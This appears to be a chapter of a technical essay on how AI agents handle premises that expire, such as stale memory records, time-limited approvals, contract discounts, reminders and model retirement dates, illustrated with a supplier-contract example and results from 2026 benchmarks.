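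Before the agent acts, StateWise changes or removes one stored record at a time and has the agent plan again. If the plan changes, the decision depends on that record. StateWise then checks the record against the repository or, if the record concerns the developer's intentions, asks the developer. Here it finds that the branch is protected and corrects the note, so the agent opens a request for review instead. If StateWise can't settle whether a record the decision depends on is right, the agent has to stop.

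Peng and colleagues tested this on 150 coding cases, each with one important record that they could falsify or remove.

| State of the record | Tasks completed correctly and safely | Runs with an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 0% |
| Wrong | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Removed | 45.3% | 9.3% |
| Wrong, with StateWise | 93.3% | 0% |

Deleting a doubtful record made the agent safer but hardly more useful, because it then lacked information it needed. On another set of cases, StateWise scored 88.7%, while agents prompted to inspect the workspace and refresh relevant information scored 42.0%. The agents followed that prompt in 105 of 150 cases and chose what to inspect themselves.

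The repairs also carried over to later tasks. In 32 sequences of four tasks, the researchers cleared everything except the stored records between tasks. With StateWise, the agent completed all three later tasks correctly in 90.6% of the sequences, compared with none without it. These cases had only one faulty record each, and simulated developers answered questions, so a real project with several conflicting records would be harder.

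StateWise finds important records much as the materiality test finds important expiries. In the supplier example, it would identify "A charges $80 a month" as important and check it against A's page. On 10 December the page would confirm the price, and the company would still sign the wrong contract.

### How long an approval stays valid

Some conditions change so fast that an approval can become invalid before anyone acts on it. In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) tested this in five simulated control systems by checking whether an action was acceptable, then checking the same action against conditions eight simulation steps later. The answer changed in 5.3% of cases for a system that assigns computing jobs and 48.4% for a wireless sensor network, with the other three systems in between.

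Those figures count changes in both directions, including actions that became acceptable. Among actions that were acceptable when approved, 3.4% to 24.7% were no longer acceptable eight steps later. Shraga and colleagues reduced this to between 0% and 1.8% by estimating how long each approval would last:

steps remaining ≈ distance from the limit / recent change per step.

Suppose a network may lose at most 10% of its data packets. It now loses 4%, and that figure has been changing by about one percentage point per step, so the approval should remain valid for about six steps. If the action will take effect in eight steps, the system rejects the approval and uses a safe alternative chosen in advance. A sudden jump in packet loss can still make this estimate wrong. The experiment used a fixed program to issue approvals, so it tested the timing rule separately from a language model's judgment.

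Shraga and colleagues propose that every approval should include the facts it was based on, the time of the check, a rule for when it expires or needs another check, and a fallback. But their rule covers only the time until an action takes effect, and the supplier contract's effects continue for two years after that.

### Comparing the lapse date with the end of the reliance period

A check at the moment of action passes a premise that ends the next day. To catch it, the program needs one more comparison. Let *L* be the lapse date and *R* the end of the reliance period. The usual check is

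now < *L*,

and the additional one is

*R* < *L*.

For the supplier, *L* is 1 July 2027 and *R* is 31 December 2028. The premise passes the usual check on the day the company signs but fails the additional check by 18 months. *TRW* (2026), a paper on when a system may rely on its stored picture of the world, states the same requirement formally. A system may authorize an extended commitment only if it has certified the facts for the whole period of the commitment.

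Suppose a manager lets an agent spend company money until the end of Friday 18 December 2026. On Thursday the agent prepares three orders.

| Order | Last payment (*R*) | Usual check on Thursday | Does the permission last until *R*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A report, with payment at once | Thursday 17 December 2026 | Pass | Yes |
| A monitor, with payment on dispatch | Tuesday 22 December 2026 | Pass | No |
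| A subscription, with 12 monthly payments | 17 November 2027 | Pass | No |

The usual check approves everything, but the additional check stops the monitor and the subscription early enough for the manager to extend the permission or for the agent to look for a shop that takes payment on Thursday.

Whether the orders are allowed depends on what the manager meant. If she only wanted the agent to stop placing orders after Friday, it needs the permission only on Thursday, and all three orders are fine. If she wanted no money to leave the account after Friday, two of them break her rule. The record should therefore give each premise its own "needed until" date, since the authority to sign a contract may matter for a minute and the contract's price for two years.

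*Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes how long a job runs from how long its authority lasts. When a premise changes, its design rejects new requests that rely on the old approval. A job already under way may continue in isolation if that is safe and useful, but nobody may use its output under the old approval. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends tracking the lifetimes of the access token, the task and the approval separately, because a token may still work after the task is complete. If the agent finishes its shopping on Wednesday, for example, the manager may want to end its permission then.

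Other conditions have to hold at all times. *BizAgentBench* (2026) gives the example of an account that holds $60 and must never fall below $20. The payment system accepts a $60 payment because the account has enough money, but the payment immediately takes the balance below $20.

If an action fails the additional comparison, the program should trigger the materiality test, not block the action automatically. For the company that needs the service for eight months, the discount also ends too early, but A is still cheaper. Three of the results from the refund example carry over: the agent keeps its choice if the lapse changes nothing, plans again if another option is now better, and stops if it would later have to act without permission. The agent also needs to be able to go ahead with a warning in cases like the contract with an exit clause, where someone has to give notice. The program can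 write most of that warning from the record. The warning should include the result of the comparison, as the most effective note did in the experiments by Su and colleagues.

The comparison can fail when an end date is missing. In the design by Cheng, Hu and colleagues, an open end date means that the fact is still true as far as the system knows. A program that treats an open end date as infinitely far away will place it after every *R*, and so pass every premise whose end date nobody looked up. The record needs separate entries for "has no end date" and "end date not found". When the date is missing and the action is hard to undo, the agent should look for the date or ask.

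### Premises that nobody recorded

None of these checks can test a premise that isn't in the record. Lyu and colleagues measured the effect by randomly deleting links between changed facts and the actions that depended on them. When they deleted 1%, 5% and 10% of these links, the system wrongly allowed 0.95%, 5.05% and 9.97% of the unsafe actions. Nearly every missing link led to a mistake because no other check covered the same fact.

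If a developer knows the premises but isn't sure which facts affect them, the system can link every fact to every premise and accept some unnecessary checks. That doesn't help when a premise is missing. Santos-Grueiro's guarantee likewise excludes facts that the policy leaves out. If the agent summarized A's page as "A: $80, B: $95" and saved only that, every check would confirm the $80 and none would cover month 7.

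*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) describes a partial remedy called AMV-Guard. Before each action, a language model proposes the premises that the action depends on. It may propose only premises that the system can tie to a stored memory, a way of checking them, or the target of the action. A separate set of rules adds the premises that the tool always requires. These rules don't depend on the model's proposals, so they can add a premise that the model left out.

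For expiring premises, a developer could write such rules for each kind of commitment. A tool for signing contracts could require a price for every month of the term. The agent would then have to find A's price from month 7 even if it had never thought about discounts. A tool that records a decision not to buy health insurance could require the end date of the person's existing cover, which would lead the agent to the freelancer's age limit. Someone still has to think of each rule, and an agent that has to enter too many dates may make some up. The program should therefore require a source for each date and reject entries without one.

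## Following a decision after it is made

If supplier A's contract has the exit clause, the company should start with A and move to B on 1 July 2027. That plan works only if someone gives notice nearly six months after the manager reads the flag. The manager may have forgotten it or left by then, so the agent should arrange a reminder when it makes the recommendation.

### Working out the reminder date

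The agent can count back from the lapse date:

reminder date = lapse date − notice period − time needed to act − margin for delay.

The discount ends on 1 July and the notice period is 30 days, so notice is due by 1 June. If the company needs two weeks to confirm B's price and approve the switch, someone has to start by 18 May. Allowing another week in case the reminder sits unread means sending it on 11 May, 51 days before the discount ends. A reminder sent 30 days before the discount ends would arrive on the day notice is due.

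The agent has to read the notice clause before it subtracts the 30 days, because they may run from the day A receives the notice, not the day the company sends it. It also has to account for weekends and holidays. Memorial Day in the US falls on 31 May in 2027, so the last working day before the deadline is Friday 28 May.

The reminder should make sense to someone who never saw the conversation in December:

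> Supplier A's price rises from $80 to $120 a month on 1 July 2027. To leave before then, give A notice by 1 June. B charged $95 in December, so check its current price first. At that price, switching saves $25 a month until December 2028.

If nobody responds, the agent should send the reminder again on 18 May. Once the company has given notice, the agent should cancel any remaining reminders.

### Where to keep the date

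An agent shouldn't rely on its language model to remember 11 May. Liu and Gabriel's PM-Bench simulates a week in which an agent makes 80 choices about everyday activities while 81 delayed tasks fall due. The agent can't see the time unless it checks a clock, and some tasks depend on news that it finds only by opening an inbox or a portal. The menu of actions also contains decoys.

Liu and Gabriel tested eight models, from small Qwen models to GPT-5.4, with different kinds of help. The overall score is 2*c* / (2*c* + *w* + *m*), where *c* is the number of correct actions, *w* the number of wrong ones and *m* the number missed.

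| Help given to the agent | Overall score | Tasks from an earlier day done on time | Rescheduled or altered tasks done on time | Wrong actions, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | 44.6% | 37.5% | 199 |
| A to-do list that it keeps itself | 62.8% | 37.5% | 41.7% | 134 |
| Periodic nudges that it can switch on | 65.1% | 50.0% | 44.4% | 178 |
| A nudge every 30 minutes | 57.8% | 35.7% | 47.2% | 489 |
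| Three helper agents and a coordinator | 45.2% | 10.7% | 20.8% | 273 |

These are averages, and GPT-5.4 scored 79.1% with the optional nudges. The tasks from an earlier day are most like the supplier reminder, and even with the best setup the agents did only half of them on time. That figure is rough because the week contains only seven such tasks. More frequent nudges led to many more wrong actions.

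Ordinary code handles dates better than a language model does. Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped*, had the model turn each delayed task into a record with a trigger, an action and a status. A program then compared the clock with the records. This method raised DeepSeek-Chat's score on PM-Bench from 67.7% to 82.9%. The model missed four of the seven tasks from an earlier day without the records and none with them. Memory systems that retrieve old notes resembling the current situation lowered the score to between 46.5% and 58.3%.

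The status field matters because plans change. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a PM-Bench task in which the user plans to call an insurance desk at a set time and later cancels the plan. One existing memory system proposed the call too early and again after the cancellation. Bei and colleagues' own system did not propose the call. When they turned off its rule for retiring a one-off task after the agent had acted on it, false alarms rose on both models they tried.

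*Memory That Looks Forward* (Groff, 2026) tested a similar safeguard on 53 synthetic cases where the user had already dealt with a commitment. A list that marked these commitments as resolved never brought one back by mistake, while the same list without the marks would have done so in all 53. Groff filled the list from the answer key, so the test doesn't show whether an agent would record the commitments correctly.

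A later event, such as a user's message, can also call for a reminder, and a clock can't detect such an event. Zhang and colleagues studied this situation in TriggerBench and compared unprompted reminders with answers to direct questions about the same fact. GPT-4o answered at least 98% of the direct questions correctly in conversations of up to 100,000 tokens (word fragments). Its rate of unprompted reminders fell from over 90% in the shortest conversations to under 40% in the longest.

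Asking for the reminder at the start helps. In TriggerBench's deadline scenarios, adding a request such as "give me a heads-up if I forget" raised the rate at which GPT-4.1 gave the reminder from 58.7% to 81.1%. In conversations of 40,000 tokens, where more text came between the request and the reminder, the rate rose from 25.9% to 58.0%, so the model still missed about two in five. Six months of a company's ordinary work could easily produce more than 40,000 tokens.

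The model can write the trigger while another program watches for it. *Long-term Task-oriented Agent* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement on tasks such as finding a house or a ticket. The model sets a time or event as the trigger, and a monitor wakes it with new information. The model has to stay silent if the information doesn't meet the user's needs. Claude Sonnet 4 handled 98% of the simple cases correctly, but only 72% of those where the user's wishes changed after the first follow-up. If the company decides in March to stay with A until September, the agent has to replace the May reminder as well as acknowledge the new plan.

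The scheduler can fail too. *Springdrift* (2026) describes a system whose agent can schedule its own reminders. By default, however, the system skips scheduled jobs once the agent has used its hourly allowance of 20 autonomous work cycles or 500,000 tokens. An entry in the manager's calendar avoids that problem and still works if the company stops using the agent.

Current agents also struggle to keep track of obligations over several weeks. *VibeLifeBench* (2026), a benchmark by Xiaohongshu's Dots Studio and Evolvent AI, has 200 simulated tasks with a median length of 29 days. Claude Opus 5 had the best average score, 32.5 out of 100. It passed 52.0% of the stage-specific checks in the first third of a task and 37.7% in the last third. In one task, a mother's passport has less validity left than her trip to Japan requires, an expiring premise that the user doesn't mention. The benchmark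 doesn't report how often agents noticed this, and the scores cover many other skills, from bookkeeping to refusing phishing emails.

### Matching news to open decisions

A reminder covers only what the agent knew in December, but A might end the discount early in March, or B might raise its price. Merimi and colleagues designed a *decision ledger* to connect such news to decisions that the user can still change.

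When the agent decides, it saves the chosen option, the alternatives, the evidence, the time of the action and the deadline for revising the choice. It also saves background facts that it found while deciding. In the restaurant example, these include the district's local nickname, the substation that supplies the restaurant, and a tram line that the user doesn't need because she is walking.

The model then writes three to eight *watch conditions*, which describe events that would spoil the plan. Its prompt requires it to name everything the activity depends on, including other names and suppliers further up the chain, and to leave out what the user doesn't need. For the dinner, one condition might be "the Gorran substation loses power", but the list shouldn't include a tram strike.

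Each new notice goes to the three open decisions that match it best, either by keywords or by similarity of meaning. This matching doesn't need a language model. At the last moment when a decision can be revised, the model reads the saved entry and the notices that reached it, then keeps or changes the choice. If no notice has arrived, the choice stands and the model isn't called again.

Merimi and colleagues tested the ledger on 128 invented decisions about dinners, train journeys, hikes and shop pickups. Half needed to change because of one decisive notice, and the other half should have stood despite related news. The background facts also contained traps, such as a mention of the substation that powers the tram. The table shows the results for keyword matching, with the share of correct final choices in the last three columns.

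| What the system matched news against | Decisive notices delivered | Misleading deliveries, out of 96 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-235B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no news delivered) | 0% | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| The request and the evidence | 62.5% | 17 | 78.9% | 60.2% | 55.5% |
| The same, plus all background facts | 100% | 89 | 93.0% | 61.7% | 54.7% |
| The same, plus watch conditions instead | 92.2% | 20 | 91.4% | 64.1% | 61.7% |
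| No matching (all news delivered) | 100% | 96 | 91.4% | 56.2% | 56.2% |

Watch conditions missed five of the 64 decisive notices but avoided most of the misleading ones. Claude did about as well with watch conditions as with all the background. They helped Ministral more, because misleading news more often led that model to drop a good choice. Claude wrote the watch conditions for all three models, so the results don't show how well a weaker model would do with its own.

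### Checking when a change takes effect

The weaker models still did badly when the matching was perfect. Merimi and colleagues gave each model only news related to its choice, none of which justified a change. These are the shares of decisions that the models kept, with 16 decisions in each row:

| What the news described | Ministral 8B | Qwen3-235B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disruption that starts after the activity | 0% | 31% | 100% |
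| A disruption that ends before it | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Something harmless | 50% | 69% | 100% |
| Trouble at a facility the user doesn't need | 25% | 63% | 100% |

The two weaker models seem to react to a disruption without checking whether it overlaps the user's plans. They would cancel dinner on Tuesday because of a power cut on Wednesday. Timing caused the most errors, but the models also abandoned many choices after harmless news.

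A program can do part of the check. For each decision, the researchers' *time filter* discards notices with a start time after the activity ends. In another set of 75 decisions, it raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 85.3% to 92.0%. Six decisions became right and one became wrong, so the gain could be chance (*p* = 0.12). Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at 97.3% and GPT-6.1 Sol at 98.7%. The filter doesn't check for disruptions that end before the activity, although a program could compare those dates just as easily.

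For the supplier contract, the activity lasts 24 months, so the filter would discard little except changes that start in 2029 or later. The watch conditions would also need to cover B, because a price rise there could make it better to stay with A. The experiments didn't test this, since none of their news concerned the rejected option, and one of the prompts told the model to avoid conditions about competing alternatives. Their decisions also stayed open for three days at most, and a contract would attract far more irrelevant news over two years.

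### Software that outlives its model

Developers who use commercial language models have to respond to published end dates. Their programs usually have the model's name written in the code. When the provider announces a shutdown date, the premise that the model will be available becomes an expiring one, and calls made after that date fail.

Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched for code changes on GitHub that replaced retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The timing analysis covers 3,933 changes and corrects for false matches using a sample that two people checked. An estimated 82% of the replacements came after the old model was shut down, and the median change was 39 days late.

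Longer notice generally went with fewer late changes, but the pattern is uneven. These figures are before the correction:

| Retired service | Notice | Changes made after shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62 days | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 days | 79% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 days | 59% |
| GPT-4 Vision preview | 183 days | 97% |
| OpenAI's Assistants API | 365 days | 14% |

Advance notice may be only part of why the Assistants API stands out. Replacing it meant rewriting code rather than changing a name, which may also have made maintainers plan ahead.

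A late change doesn't always mean that users saw a failure. Among the genuine late replacements in the checked sample, 40% were repairs, 45% were planned changes that mentioned no breakage, and 14% were tidying up. Some failures were hard to notice. After one shutdown, an app that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Kim could find only changes whose descriptions named the old model, so the study misses projects that nobody fixed and projects that switched early without naming the old model.

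The median replacement added 14 lines of code, so for many maintainers the lack of a timely reminder was probably a bigger obstacle than a lack of time. In 85 projects that went through more than one retirement, 73% of the changes were late the first time and the same share were late afterwards, although the later fixes came sooner after the shutdown. Applications built on a fine-tuned model needed a median of 693 added lines, so their maintainers would need a much earlier reminder.

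Kim suggests an automatic check that compares the model names in a project's code with the providers' retirement lists and makes the project's tests fail before the shutdown date. Kim argues that this would have prevented most of the late changes, but the study didn't try it. The check would reach whoever is working on the code at the time, whereas an email may go only to the person who opened the account, possibly a contractor who has since left.

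### A flag now or a reminder later

A flag and a reminder cost different things and fail for different reasons.

| | Flag on 10 December | Reminder on 11 May |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | A few sentences for the manager to read | A stored date, a scheduler that still works in May, and another message |
| Fails when | The agent misses the expiry, or the manager ignores or forgets the flag | The date is wrong, the message reaches nobody, or the company can no longer change course |
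| What the company can still change | The supplier, the terms and the length of the contract | Whether to use the exit clause |

Without the exit clause, a reminder in May can't recover any of the extra $360 that A costs, because the company's last chance to choose B was the day it signed. The reminder could still help with the budget. A flag before signing could save the whole $360, or prompt the company to negotiate an exit clause so it could revise the decision later.

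If the company responds to the flag by choosing B, it has no reason to hear about A's discount in May. In that case the agent should not set a reminder, because a reminder would be as unwelcome as a false flag.

With the exit clause, the company needs both messages, because starting with A costs $2,190 if it switches on time but $2,640 if it never does. Let *q* be the chance that it gives notice on time, and suppose that otherwise it never switches. Starting with A then costs, on average,

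$2,190 + $450 × (1 − *q*),

which is less than B's $2,280 only if *q* is above 80%. A company that notices late loses less, and it still comes out ahead if it switches up to three months late. But if the agent can't set a dependable reminder and nobody at the company is likely to remember, it should recommend B in December.
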